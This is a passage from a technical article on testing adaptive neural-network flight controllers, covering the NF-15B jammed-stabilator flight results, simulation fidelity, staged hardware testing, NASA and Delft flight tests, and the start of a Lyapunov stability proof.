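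Others changed the update rule. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, reduces the remedies to two ideas, limiting the weights and adding damping. The NF-15B used both. *Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control* (1984) proposed a modified rule that guarantees convergence if the system starts within a certain region. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that a simple adaptive loop with hard weight limits stays bounded for a class of neglected modes. This result is limited, because an aircraft can oscillate forever at a constant amplitude and still be bounded.

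Engineers can also limit the adaptation gain. In the earlier model with one weight, faster adaptation reduced the delay the loop could tolerate, and Nguyen shows that under the standard rule the tolerable delay shrinks to zero as the gain rises. In a simulation with fast adaptation, a delay of 0.002 s destabilised the standard rule. Nguyen's modified rule tolerated almost 0.28 s, but the output settled at 1.5 when the command was 1. The same method stabilised Rohrs's plant with a phase margin of 45 degrees, but the steady output was about 90 percent of the command.

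Damping also makes the results depend on the size of the command, so a test at half stick is weak evidence of behavior at full stick. When Nguyen doubled the command, the output with one common type of damping was only 1.7 times as large. With the type used on the NF-15B, the frequency and amplitude of the oscillations changed.

### The counterexample on a small drone

Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues reproduced the failure on a small uncrewed aircraft in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (2011). An adaptive controller without a neural network adjusted the turn-rate commands sent to a commercial autopilot. The researchers passed the measured turn rate through a software filter that imitated a neglected mode with a natural frequency of 1.5 radians per second. With the filter in place, the lag reached half a cycle at a frequency of about 1.6 radians per second.

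In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the aircraft followed commands well at 0.1 and 0.5 radians per second. At 1 radian per second, tracking broke down for about 20 s, and the controller commanded turn rates of up to 100 degrees per second before it recovered. At 1.6 radians per second, the loop became unstable. The weights also drifted at this frequency in flight. A damping term like the NF-15B's kept the loop stable, but the aircraft then failed to follow even the constant part of the command.

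Two other hardware-in-the-loop tests would have passed if they had ended sooner. In one, the researchers simulated a lightly damped structural vibration and added a disturbance at the same frequency. The oscillations died away after about 10 s. The researchers later removed the disturbance, and when they reapplied it 20 s after removing it, the weights drifted at once and the loop became unstable. In the other test, they locked an aileron and the controller recovered in about 20 s, but it went unstable when they freed the aileron 100 s after locking it. Tests should therefore apply each disturbance more than once, and remove failures as well as insert them.

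The NF-15B team also had a simulation that was too favourable. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that an early version of the fixed controller had very high gains and coped with the simulated failures almost unaided, but did not suppress structural vibrations enough. After the team lowered the gains to fix this, failures became much harder to handle and the network had to contribute far more, so the earlier simulation results were a poor guide to the network that flew.

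### Adding delay, actuator limits and noise in software

Engineers can add many of the missing effects to a desktop simulation with little effort. They can simulate a delay with a queue that holds each signal for a set number of frames. The simulated aircraft should run with a shorter time step than the controller, because otherwise the shortest possible delay is a whole frame. On the NF-15B, one frame was six times as long as the delay that destabilised Nguyen's example.

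Delays also vary. On the drone, the adaptive controller ran 100 times a second but exchanged data with the autopilot only 20 times a second. If sensor readings arrive at that rate, the update rule uses each one five times. A good test repeats readings in this way, drops occasional frames and varies the delay at random. It also includes a late frame, because an update rule that assumes a fixed time between steps will learn too little when the real interval is longer.

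A control surface at its position limit cannot respond to a larger command, so the error remains and the learning rule keeps changing the weights. In the worked step from the first section, the weight started at −0.1. If a surface stayed at its limit for 3 s with the same input and error signal, the weight would reach about −2.1. Once the surface could move again, that input's contribution would be about 21 times as large as before. A limit on the surface's speed causes extra lag. Oscillating a surface 10 degrees either way at 5 radians per second requires a peak speed of 50 degrees per second, so an actuator limited to 40 degrees per second will fall behind.

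The simulation should apply both limits after the controller's output and record how long each surface spends at them. Failures make the position limit more important. When the NF-15B's left stabilator jammed 4 degrees from its normal position, the right one moved 3 degrees to compensate for the pitch, and each aileron moved more than 5.5 degrees to stop the roll. The surfaces that moved then had less travel left in one direction. Bomben and colleagues found that, even without a failure, the normal errors during a full-stick roll tended to drive the weights towards high gains, which could cause sustained oscillations.

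Sensor noise can move the weights even if its average is zero. Suppose the true and desired outputs in Rohrs's controller are both zero, and the sensor reads n. The error is then −n, and the rule gives ky′ = n·(−n) = −n², which is never positive. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is too fast for the plant to follow, ky falls by 0.01 per second on average. Starting from −1, it would pass the stability limit of −17 in less than half an hour.

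This drift occurs only because the same noise appears in both the output and the error. A simulation that adds separate random noise to each controller input removes the correlation, and therefore the drift. The noise must enter at the sensor, before the signal branches, and should ideally be recorded from the real sensor. Dobrokhodov and colleagues saw the standard rule's weights slowly diverge in turbulent flight with no neglected mode added. Noise caused no such trouble in the NF-15B flights, probably partly because of the dead zones.

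### The jammed-stabilator flights

A dead zone that filters out noise can also filter out errors that the network should correct. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes how this happened in flight. The team froze the left stabilator at its trim position (where it was holding the aircraft steady), or at 2 or 4 degrees from trim. The 2- and 4-degree offsets jolted the aircraft at first, but once it settled, its response to small stick movements was practically the same in all three cases. Without adaptation, moving the stick forward or back produced more roll than pitch.

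Two test pilots flew at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. In the formation task, they kept the wingtip lined up with part of the canopy of an F-18 flying alongside, moved away, and returned with increasing aggressiveness. In the tracking task, they followed an F-18 through a 3 g turn and held the gun sight on it. The pilots rated each task on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1 (satisfactory handling), 4 to 6 are Level 2, and 7 to 9 are Level 3. Pilot-induced oscillation has a separate scale from 1 to 6, where lower is also better.

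The following table gives the formation ratings. "Acquisition" means returning to the right position, and "tracking" means holding it. Where the pilot rated the axes separately, the first number is for pitch and the second for roll.

| Jam | Pilot | Acquisition, network off | Acquisition, network on | Tracking, off | Tracking, on | Oscillation, off | Oscillation, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
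| None | A | 2 | – | 2 | – | 1 | – |
| None | B | 3 | – | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| At trim, first attempt | A | 6 | – | 5 | – | 4 | – |
| At trim, second attempt | A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4, then 3 |
| At trim | B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4/7 | 4 | 2/4 |
| 2° from trim | A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2° from trim | B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4/7 | 2 | 2/5 |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4° from trim | B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4/4 | 2 | 2/2 |

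The network did not consistently improve handling. With the network on and the jam at 2 degrees, Pilot A found the aircraft almost as good as undamaged, less sluggish and without noticeable coupling between pitch and roll. The measurements support this. The network moved the peak of the pitch response from 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second and reduced the unwanted roll near that frequency by about 30 percent. But Pilot B gave two Level 3 ratings for roll and reported roll oscillations with the network on.

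The 3 g tracking ratings were also mixed.

| Jam | Pilot | Acquisition, network off | Acquisition, network on | Tracking, off | Tracking, on | Oscillation, off | Oscillation, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| At trim | B | 4/6 | 3/6 | 4/5 | 3 to 5/4.5 | 2/2 | 5/1 |
| 2° from trim | B | 2/5 | 5/6 | 2.5/3 | 6/6 | 2/2 | 4/2 |

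Here the network made Pilot B's pitch oscillations worse, while the roll oscillations stayed the same or improved. The network's effect on pitch and roll therefore depended on the task and the pilot.

### Why the network left the roll oscillation alone

To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the weights recorded at the end of each formation task, froze them in a linear model of the aircraft and calculated its response to the stick. Normally, the roll response weakens gradually as the stick moves faster. In the two flights with Level 3 ratings, it instead dropped sharply above 4 to 5 radians per second.

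Most of this came from one weight in the pitch network, WQ4, which multiplies the roll command to cancel the pitching that the command causes on the damaged aircraft. WQ4 was 0.33 for Pilot B's flight with the jam at 2 degrees. Setting it to zero in the model made the roll response look normal again but brought back much of the unwanted pitching.

A better solution was to change the roll network's weight on the roll command, WP1, from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5. The controller subtracts the network's output, so a more negative WP1 strengthens the roll command. When Bosworth and Williams-Hayes made this change and left WQ4 at 0.33, the model's roll response returned to what the designers wanted, with no apparent drawback. A similar combination had occurred in flight with the jam at 4 degrees, when Pilot B's WQ4 was also fairly high but WP1 offset its effect and there was no oscillation. The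 evidence for this remedy is a calculation, because nobody flew the 2-degree case again with the corrected weight.

The dead zone kept the network from finding the correction itself. The team had based the dead zone's width on moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres, but formation flying is mainly a pitch task and produces only small roll errors. After the initial jolt from the failure, the roll error stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation, so the roll weights hardly changed.

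For example, using invented numbers, suppose the largest roll-rate error in the simulated manoeuvres is 5 degrees per second and the dead zone is 120 percent of this, or 6 degrees per second. A roll-rate oscillation of 4 degrees per second either way, at 4 radians per second, rocks the wings by 1 degree to each side. A pilot keeping a wingtip lined up with another aircraft's canopy will notice this and try to correct it, but the network treats the error as zero because it is inside the dead zone.

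Bosworth and Williams-Hayes conclude that the dead zone should be smaller, but warn that the network must not become too sensitive. If the dead zone is too small, the weights may drift as in Rohrs's example. Engineers can look for a suitable width with two sets of simulations. Long flights of an undamaged aircraft in turbulence give the smallest dead zone that prevents drift. Flights of a damaged aircraft with small oscillations give the largest one that still lets the network correct them. If the first value is larger than the second, no single width will work, and the rule needs a different test, such as one based on the average size of the error over several seconds.

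Weight limits need similar care. In the formation flights, the pitch network's weight on the pitch command usually reached its limit of −0.5, and a wider limit might have improved pitch tracking. But in the flights with a destabilised aircraft, the same weight reached the same limit while the high-frequency stability margin was shrinking. On the drone, the researchers also tested L1 control, a newer adaptive method that filters its corrections, but the limits they set in hardware-in-the-loop tests were too tight. Turbulence in flight pushed the controller against those limits and caused oscillations for about 3 s.

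According to Bomben and colleagues, the NF-15B needed a great deal of tuning, which they say contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen failures. Later tests also provide weaker evidence if they use the same failures the team used to tune the controller. Engineers should keep some failures out of the tuning and use them only for the final test.

### Pilots adapt too

Pilot A's two attempts with the jam at trim show how practice can distort a comparison. On the first attempt, without the network, the pilot gave ratings of 6 and 5 and described a "real huge" tendency to oscillate. A fault in one of the aircraft's control channels ended that flight before the team could engage the network. On a later date, the pilot rated the same failure 3 and 3 without the network, and 3 and 3 again with it on.

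If the team had not repeated the test without the network, they would have credited the network with improving the ratings from Level 2 to Level 1, the one-level improvement the project had set out to demonstrate. The usual test sequence made this mistake more likely, because the pilots flew each failure first without the network and then with it. They also worked up from small failures to large ones, so they had practised before they met the hardest cases. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who fly only the larger failures. Varying the order of the runs with and without the network would also help, if safety allows.

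The pilots' adaptation also affected the network. To make the damaged aircraft pitch without rolling, they unconsciously moved the stick diagonally, which gave the network correlated pitch and roll signals. The pitch errors were large enough to change the pitch network's weights, including WQ4, but the roll network's weights barely changed.

A scripted pilot does not move the stick diagonally to cancel a roll, learn from the last attempt or chase a small error until the aircraft oscillates. The type of input also affects the measurements. For the jam at trim without adaptation, pitch damping was 0.72 with automated stick movements in the simulation, 0.50 to 0.52 with pilots in the simulator, and 0.43 in flight.

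A simple mathematical model of a pilot can fill part of the gap. It moves the stick in proportion to the position error after a reaction delay, and adds some sideways stick to each pitch correction. Engineers can increase the model's gain until the aircraft starts to oscillate, and compare that gain with the network on and off. Pilot B's experience suggests this test is worthwhile, because the oscillation tendency in the tracking task disappeared when the pilot made gentler corrections.

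### Scores that hide a problem

Tests are usually scored by average tracking error, but Rohrs's plant shows that this score can reveal little about how close a system is to instability. In steady flight the plant gives y = 2u. Substituting u = ky·y + kr·r shows that the output equals the command whenever kr = 0.5 − ky. These gain combinations form a line like the one Åström described. The table lists four points on the line and, for each, the factor by which the feedback gain could increase before the complete plant becomes unstable.

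| ky | kr | Steady error | Tolerable increase in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 0 | 17 times |
| −5 | 5.5 | 0 | 3.4 times |
| −10 | 10.5 | 0 | 1.7 times |
| −16 | 16.5 | 0 | 1.06 times |

If the weights drift slowly from the top row to the bottom row, the steady error stays at zero while the stability margin almost disappears.

An average can also hide unwanted motion in another axis. If the score covers only pitch after a pitch command, the aircraft can roll heavily and still score well. Reducing coupling between axes can also conflict with keeping a good response in the commanded axis. The weight WQ4 reduced the pitching caused by roll commands but spoiled the roll response and contributed to the oscillation, so a test that scored only the coupling would have given that weight a good score. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no well-established limits for coupling between axes and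 called for better measures.

The measures in the following table would cover these gaps. The time windows and frequency range are suggestions.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest stability margins | Freeze the weights in copies of the run at regular intervals | A loop close to instability despite good tracking |
| Off-axis response | Peak roll rate divided by peak pitch rate after a pitch-only command, and the reverse for roll | Coupling between axes |
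| Worst 3 s | Highest average error in any 3 s period | A brief loss of control in a long, quiet run |
| Small oscillations | Size of the error between 2 and 15 radians per second, including errors inside the dead zone | Oscillations that the network ignores |
| Weight drift | Change in each weight per hour of steady flight | Slow failures that a short run misses |
| Time at actuator limits | Share of the run that each surface spends at its position or speed limit | Learning from errors that the surface cannot correct |

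Each measure needs its own limit. Combining them into one total would allow good tracking to compensate for a lost stability margin.

The limits also have to agree with what pilots experience. For the jam at trim without adaptation, one standard formula predicted average Cooper-Harper ratings of 6.5 to 8.4, depending on the data used, but the pilots gave ratings between 3 and 6. Bomben and colleagues first concentrated on the initial jolt and on following the reference model. Piloted simulation then convinced them that coupling mattered more. In flight, the pilots coped with the coupling better than expected, which suggested that preventing pilot-induced oscillation might be more important for a safe recovery.

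## Moving from software to hardware, piloted simulation and flight

The roll oscillation and the pilots' diagonal stick movements on the NF-15B appeared in flight, after the software had passed its ground tests. If engineers replace only one simulated part with the real one at each step, any new fault usually comes from that part or its connections, so they know where to start looking.

The following table lists the steps for an adaptive network. The last column suggests what engineers should know before they take each one.

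| Step | What becomes real | Faults that can appear for the first time | Evidence to have first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop to flight computer | Processor, timing, data buses | Late commands, rounding, wrong signs or units | The network meets its closed-loop requirements on the desktop, with delay to spare |
| Script to pilot in the simulator | Human reactions | Pilot-induced oscillation, unpredictable handling | Both computers give the same results within a set tolerance |
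| Simulator to parked aircraft | Wiring, sensors, actuators | Reversed connections, slow actuators, sensor noise | Pilots find the handling acceptable with and without failures |
| First flights, network learning but not controlling | Aerodynamics, turbulence, vibration | Weights that drift or settle at wrong values | The network's output cannot reach the control surfaces |
| Flights with the network in control | The complete loop | Interactions between network, aircraft and pilot | The learned values are plausible, and the aircraft can survive a sudden network failure in simulation |

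Some faults, such as late commands, appear only on hardware. A slow calculation makes a desktop simulation take longer, but on an aircraft it delays the command. The flight computer on the Cessna Citation ran its control loop 1,000 times a second, which left 1 millisecond for each step. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* that one part of the learning was too slow for this and ran only 20 times a second. They used ground tests on the flight computer to find out how much data each update could process.

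### The same manoeuvre on two computers

The NF-15B team used scripted stick and pedal inputs to compare the all-software version of the neural network with the version on the research computer that would fly. That computer had three processor boards, two for the experiments and one for communication with the aircraft. Larson and colleagues plot the results from both versions but give no numerical measure of how closely they agree.

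The earlier check case used inputs from a file, but this test closed the loop through the simulated aircraft. A small difference between the computers could therefore change the aircraft's motion, and through it the weights. The shape of a mismatch helps engineers find its cause. A constant shift in time suggests a communication delay, and a gap that slowly widens suggests that the weights in the two versions have diverged. A sudden gap may mean that the error left the dead zone in only one version.

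Both versions flew the same simulated aircraft, so an error in its aerodynamics would affect them equally and produce no mismatch. The script also could not react to the aircraft. The team therefore had pilots fly the simulator with each network, and inserted faults into the surrounding system. Larson and colleagues report that all the results were acceptable.

### Driving the simulation with a recorded flight

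To check the simulated aircraft against data from the real one, the team drove the simulation with the pilot's recorded movements from the flight at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, in which the left stabilator "jammed" at its trim position.

The aircraft's motion and the outputs of the pitch and roll networks matched the flight very well. Only the small yaw signal did not, and Larson and colleagues point out that yaw is difficult to match even on an undamaged aircraft.

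The match in bank angle is stronger evidence than it may seem, because errors in roll rate accumulate in the bank angle. A constant error of 1 degree per second in the simulated roll rate would make the bank angle wrong by 10 degrees after 10 seconds.

However, a good controller can hide errors in the simulated aircraft. Let r be the desired response, y the actual response, u the control command, K the controller's gain and b the effectiveness of the control surface. In steady conditions, a simple loop gives:

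u = K(r − y) and y = b·u

Together, these give y = r·Kb/(1 + Kb). With r = 1, K = 9 and b = 1, the response and the command are both 0.90. If the real surface is 20 percent weaker than the simulated one, so that b = 0.8, the response falls only to about 0.88, but the command rises to about 1.10. The aircraft's motion would then differ from the simulation by 2 percent, and the command by 22 percent. The surface positions and network outputs are therefore the most informative signals to compare. The close match in the pitch and roll networks supports the NF-15B simulation more than the match in motion alone would.

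Small delays are also hard to see in such plots. If the simulation responds 0.05 s too early, a slow movement at 1 radian per second differs from the flight by at most 5 percent of its amplitude. At 4 radians per second, roughly where Pilot B's roll oscillation occurred, the same delay reduces the phase margin by about 11 degrees. Engineers should therefore compare the timing at several frequencies as well as the overall shape of the curves.

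The comparison covered one flight condition and the mildest of the stabilator failures. It was also made after the flight, which is easier than predicting the result beforehand. The jam was artificial in both cases, so the match gives little indication of how well a simulation would represent torn metal or a bent hinge. The pilot was outside the closed loop.

Recorded pilot inputs also helped the team decide which tests to fly. In simulation, the team made the network command a sudden, extreme surface movement during various manoeuvres, and ruled out conditions in which the load on any part of the aircraft exceeded 80 percent of its design limit. In a few cases, the scripted stick movements had contributed to the high loads, so the team repeated the runs with recorded pilot inputs and flew the condition if the load then stayed within 80 percent. The recorded inputs were more realistic because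 pilots had compensated for the reduced stability in ways that the script did not.

### Learning before controlling

Flight tests can begin cautiously by letting the network learn without using its output. In the NF-15B flights of 2003, the network learned corrections to the aerodynamic estimates, but the controller did not use them. According to Emami and colleagues, earlier simulations in which the controller did use the corrections had given promising results.

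Flying the network without letting it control the aircraft exposes it to real noise, turbulence and sensor delays at little risk. This suits indirect adaptation, in which a network learns a model of the aircraft. Suppose the network estimates that each degree of stabilator movement produces a pitch acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared, when the true value is 5. If the stabilator moves 2 degrees, the network predicts 20 and the sensors measure 10. The network can use this difference to correct its estimate without controlling the stabilator, and the prediction error shrinks as it learns.

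Flying with the network's output disconnected is less useful for direct adaptation, which the second phase used. In direct adaptation, the network learns from the difference between the desired and actual motion. It cannot reduce that difference while disconnected, so its weights may keep moving until they reach their limits, as in a replay test. The flight can still show whether the calculations run on time and how noise affects the weights, but the final weights don't show what the network would learn while controlling the aircraft.

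Engineers can then limit the network's authority, for example by passing on only a quarter of its output. However, the network may learn to compensate for the reduction. Without a damping term or a weight limit, it would keep adjusting until its weights were four times as large, and restoring full authority would then make the correction four times too strong. Engineers should reset or rescale the weights whenever they change the authority. A fixed cap on the output avoids this problem for small corrections, but the weights can still grow uncontrollably while the output is at the cap.

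### Starting with small failures

The NF-15B pilots could select the severity of each stabilator jam or canard failure from the cockpit. Larson and colleagues list canard multipliers from 0.8 down to −0.5, although later flights went beyond this range. The team allowed the 4-degree jams and the −0.5 multiplier only up to a dynamic pressure of 550 pounds per square foot, compared with 733 for the milder failures. Aerodynamic forces are proportional to dynamic pressure, so the lower limit reduced the highest possible loads by about 25 percent.

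The pilot could also choose between two sets of flight limits. The narrower set allowed roll rates of up to 75 degrees per second and a vertical acceleration of 2.1 g, and the wider set allowed 300 degrees per second and 5 g. If the aircraft went outside the selected limits, it returned to its conventional controller. Engineers in the control room watched the network's weights on charts and in tables during the flight.

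A small failure may not test the network. If the errors stay inside the dead zone, the weights do not change, and good handling shows only that the fixed controller could compensate for the failure. Before using such a flight to justify testing a larger failure, engineers should check that the weights changed in the expected direction.

The choice of flight condition provides further protection. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, describes later tests on an F/A-18 fighter, flown at 25,000 feet and an indicated airspeed of 240 knots. At that speed, no unexpected combination of surface deflections could overload the structure, and the altitude left room to recover from a loss of control. The pilots began with doublets, then captured set pitch and bank angles and performed sideslips, full rolls, turns at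 2.5 g and rapid roll reversals at 2 g before flying close behind another aircraft.

### How far to trust a simulation

Some failures are too dangerous to test in flight, so engineers have to rely on simulation. NASA's standard for judging when this is reasonable, NASA-STD-7009, grew out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that mission, engineers estimated the damage from a piece of foam using a model based on tests of pieces hundreds of times smaller.

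The standard scores a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including code verification, validation, the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results, and how sensitive the results are to changes in the inputs. For validation, a simulation gets a low score for agreeing with simple reference cases and the highest score for agreeing with the real system in its real environment. Users of the results can compare each score with the level their decision requires.

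The scores apply to a particular use of the simulation. The recorded-flight comparison is good validation evidence for an NF-15B with a stabilator jammed at trim, but much weaker evidence for one with a missing wingtip. The same simulation may be good enough for a fixed controller but not for an adaptive one, because a simulation error that is harmless over 10 seconds can move the weights in the wrong direction and have a much larger effect after 10 minutes. An assessment for an adaptive network should therefore include long runs and compare the weights as well as the aircraft's motion.

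Regulators face a similar question when a manufacturer wants to replace tests with calculations. Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* describes certification by analysis as replacing some tests with virtual assessments and possibly helping technologies mature faster. Under US and European rules, a manufacturer can use calculations "based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing" to show how a large aeroplane flies. The FAA has guidance on replacing some crash tests of seats with analysis, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a memorandum on simulating the structures of large aeroplanes. In both documents, the agencies expect the applicant to validate the model against physical tests.

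It is difficult to justify replacing flight tests of an adaptive network with simulation. Doing so would avoid the most risk for severe failures, but these also have the least flight data. A manufacturer could reasonably argue for relying on simulation for failures between two that it had flown, provided that the simulation had predicted the results of both in advance. For damage well beyond anything flown, it would be hard to show that the simulation was as accurate as a test.

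### NASA's F/A-18 flights

After the NF-15B, NASA moved to simpler controllers. Emami and colleagues attribute this to concern about the complexity of the earlier design and its unpredictable behaviour in unexpected conditions. The simpler controllers adapted in flight but contained no neural networks. Each added only a few adaptive parameters for pitch and roll to a fixed controller.

The aircraft simulation was good. Miller reports in *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* that flights with the fixed controller alone agreed well with predictions, although the handling had some deficiencies. The adaptive controllers still produced surprises at each level of testing.

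In piloted simulation, according to Hanson and colleagues, the simplest controller worked well for failures its equations could represent. With other failures, or when the pilot moved the stick quickly, it could not remove the error completely and kept adapting. The control surfaces reached their speed limits, and the aircraft unexpectedly became unstable. The designers therefore added a damping term in a second version and slowed its learning during large motions. A third version had an extra parameter for outside disturbances.

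The second version then caused a severe pilot-induced oscillation in flight. The team had simulated a loss of roll damping, the natural resistance to rolling, while the pilot held position behind another aircraft. The adaptive roll parameter had reached the right value to cancel the failure. But the vortex from the lead aircraft's wingtip was lifting one wing more than the other, which added a steady bias to the roll error. The update rule multiplied this error by the roll rate, so when the aircraft rolled in one direction, the parameter moved to zero and no longer cancelled the failure. About 2 s later, the parameter had the right size but the wrong sign, which doubled the effect of the failure and set off the oscillation.

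Reproducing this on the ground would have required a simulation of the other aircraft's wake, a pilot trying to hold formation, and a network or parameter that had already adapted. Hanson and colleagues suggest filtering steady signals out of the roll controller's inputs, as the team had already done for pitch. They also argue that flights with a pilot in a full-size aircraft can reveal problems that may not appear in simulations or in flights of small remotely piloted aircraft.

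On an undamaged aircraft, the third version performed worse than the fixed controller. In one tracking task, the pilot gave it a rating of 5 for acquiring the target and reported more pitch bobbing than expected. The tracking error was only slightly higher than with the fixed controller, so an automatic score based on that error would probably not have revealed the problem.

In *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues tested the same three versions with other failures. With one failure, sideways stick movements also made the aircraft pitch. With the third version, all three pilots rated precise tracking the same as on the undamaged aircraft. The results with a frozen stabilator were less clear. One of the two pilots gave all the controllers the same ratings, and the other preferred the simplest adaptive version,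 although the most complex one had reduced the tracking error more.

NASA completed ten research flights in 2011 and concluded that the controllers, though much simpler than the NF-15B's network, improved handling about as much. The flights also revealed several kinds of adverse interaction between the pilot and the controller, and the team identified fixes for them.

NASA used substitute aircraft to reduce the risk of testing adaptive controllers. Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky, in *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, flew a small-scale model of an airliner with and without adaptation. For the Space Launch System rocket, Miller, Orr and colleagues (2015) describe simulations with random variations, then hardware-in-the-loop tests, then flights on an F/A-18 in place of the rocket. The adaptive part changed the overall gain of the rocket's controller.

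### Learning to fly a Cessna Citation

The 2022 and 2023 flights of Delft University of Technology's Citation went further in one respect, because the controller started each trial with no knowledge of the aircraft. It used reinforcement learning, learning which actions give the lowest long-term cost. It fitted a simple linear model to recent measurements and estimated the cost with a quadratic formula, instead of using a neural network.

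Each trial began with 20 to 25 s of preset surface movements, which gave the controller data to learn from. The team's first approach was to freeze the model after this, train the controller, and freeze that too before testing it. This sequence made each stage easier to check, but only five of the ten trials met the team's criteria. In two of the failures, the controller had learned a model with the wrong signs, and in one of these its commands were also reversed.

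Checking the signs before the controller took over might have prevented this, since engineers know which way an elevator should pitch an aircraft. The researchers lacked accurate models of the aircraft's sensors, so they had difficulty studying the effects of noise and delay in desktop simulations. A fault like this could therefore plausibly result from the gap between simulation and flight.

The roll trials showed a drawback of learning before controlling. Left alone, the aircraft gradually rolls away from level flight, and in one trial it had done so by the end of the learning phase. A long learning phase gives better data, but there may not be enough time for one if the aircraft is not stable by itself.

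From August 2023, the controller kept learning while it flew, and all 11 remaining trials that month succeeded. Continuous learning may not be the only reason, because the team had also improved the test signals and the timing. The success criteria were also fairly generous, since two of the earlier trials counted as successes despite an oscillating response.

In December 2023, the pilots moved the flaps or landing gear while the controller was learning. Konatala and colleagues report that the controller coped with extending the landing gear and with moving the flaps to 15 degrees and back, but failed in both trials in which the flaps went on to 40 degrees. When the flaps had already been at 40 degrees before the controller started, the response had been slightly oscillatory but acceptable. This suggests that learning to fly a changed aircraft from the start is easier than adjusting to a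 change in flight, as a controller must after a real failure.

For one task with continuous learning, the team found similar responses in desktop simulations of the design, simulations with the generated code, and flight data. They had also planned to connect the flight computer to a simulated aircraft, but had to skip this step because no suitable version of the aircraft model was available. The flight computer therefore seems not to have run in closed loop with a moving aircraft, real or simulated, until it flew.

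The team also tested the controller on only one axis at a time, with automatic commands instead of a pilot's. They did not test it against its requirements for turbulence, engine failure or handling qualities. The aircraft's ordinary controls remained mechanically connected to the pilots' yoke, which made the early failures much less dangerous than they would have been on an aircraft with purely electronic controls.

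*Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) describes another controller for a Citation, a deep-learning one that the researchers expected to fly on the same aircraft later. Their simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it left out the real aircraft's sensor delays, estimated at about 0.015 s for rotation rates, 0.1 s for the angle of attack and 0.3 s for airspeed.

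### Networks that learned before take-off

Most of the better-known recent flights used networks that had learned in simulation and did not change during flight. These flights provide evidence about the gap between simulation and flight, but not about the effects of learning in flight.

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental control software in flight, with safety pilots on board. Machine-learning agents from a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, first controlled it in December 2022. After the first flights, DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023, the agents flew practice dogfights against a piloted F-16. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software between flights.

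*Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) reports a smaller example, using field experiments with small drones. The researchers trained the network in simulation and did not let it learn further in flight. They found that the simulation had to include a realistic actuator delay and varied aircraft dynamics for the network to work on the real drone.

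In May and June 2025, the aircraft maker Saab and the software company Helsing flew an AI agent on a Gripen E fighter, again after training in simulation. *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI On Rafale Fighter* (AirPro News, September 2026) reported flight tests of two AI cockpit algorithms intended for a version of the Rafale due in the 2030s. These flights show that manufacturers are bringing AI into fighter cockpits, but they are not evidence that an adaptive network can safely control an aircraft after a failure.

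## What mathematical analysis adds to testing

The tests described so far, in simulation and in flight, cover a finite number of runs. A mathematical proof can cover every starting state, pilot command and failure within stated limits, including combinations that nobody thought to test. But the proof applies to equations that the real aircraft may not follow.

The simplest analysis covers only the code. Jacklin and colleagues describe static analysis tools, which check software, without running it, for faults such as variables with no starting value and numbers too large for the computer to store. One tool checked hundreds of thousands of lines of spacecraft code in less than half an hour. The unchecked exponential function in NASA's research model is the kind of fault these tools look for. The tools can raise false alarms, and they do not show how the aircraft will fly.

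### A stability proof for one weight

A marble in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom. Because its energy never increases, one can tell without calculating its path that it will stay in the bowl. Lyapunov's method applies this idea to other systems. Engineers look for a quantity V that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves.

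A pitch controller with one weight is enough to show the method. Let e be the error in pitch rate, k the strength of the fixed feedback, W the weight and B its input. The controller commands the reference model's acceleration plus k·e, minus the network's output W·B. The damage adds an unwanted acceleration. Suppose an ideal weight W* would cancel all of this except a small remainder δ, and let v = W − W* be the error in the weight. The pitch-rate error then follows:

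e′ = −k·e + v·B − δ

A suitable V combines both errors, with G as the adaptation gain:

V = e²/2 + v²/(2G)

If W* is constant, v changes at the same rate as W, so the rate of change of V is:

V′ = −k·e² − e·δ + v·(e·B + W′/G)

Nobody knows v, so the designer chooses the update rule W′ = −G·e·B, which makes the last bracket zero. This is the NF-15B's rule without the damping term, with e as the error signal. It leaves V′ = −k·e² − e·δ.

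If δ is zero, V never increases, so neither error can grow without limit. If δ can be as large as D, V is guaranteed to fall only while e is larger than D/k. When e is smaller, V can rise and the equation puts no limit on the weight, so the proof doesn't rule out weight drift.

The damping term L closes this gap. With the full rule, W′ = −G(e·B + L·|e|·W), and with W* no larger than M, the result is:

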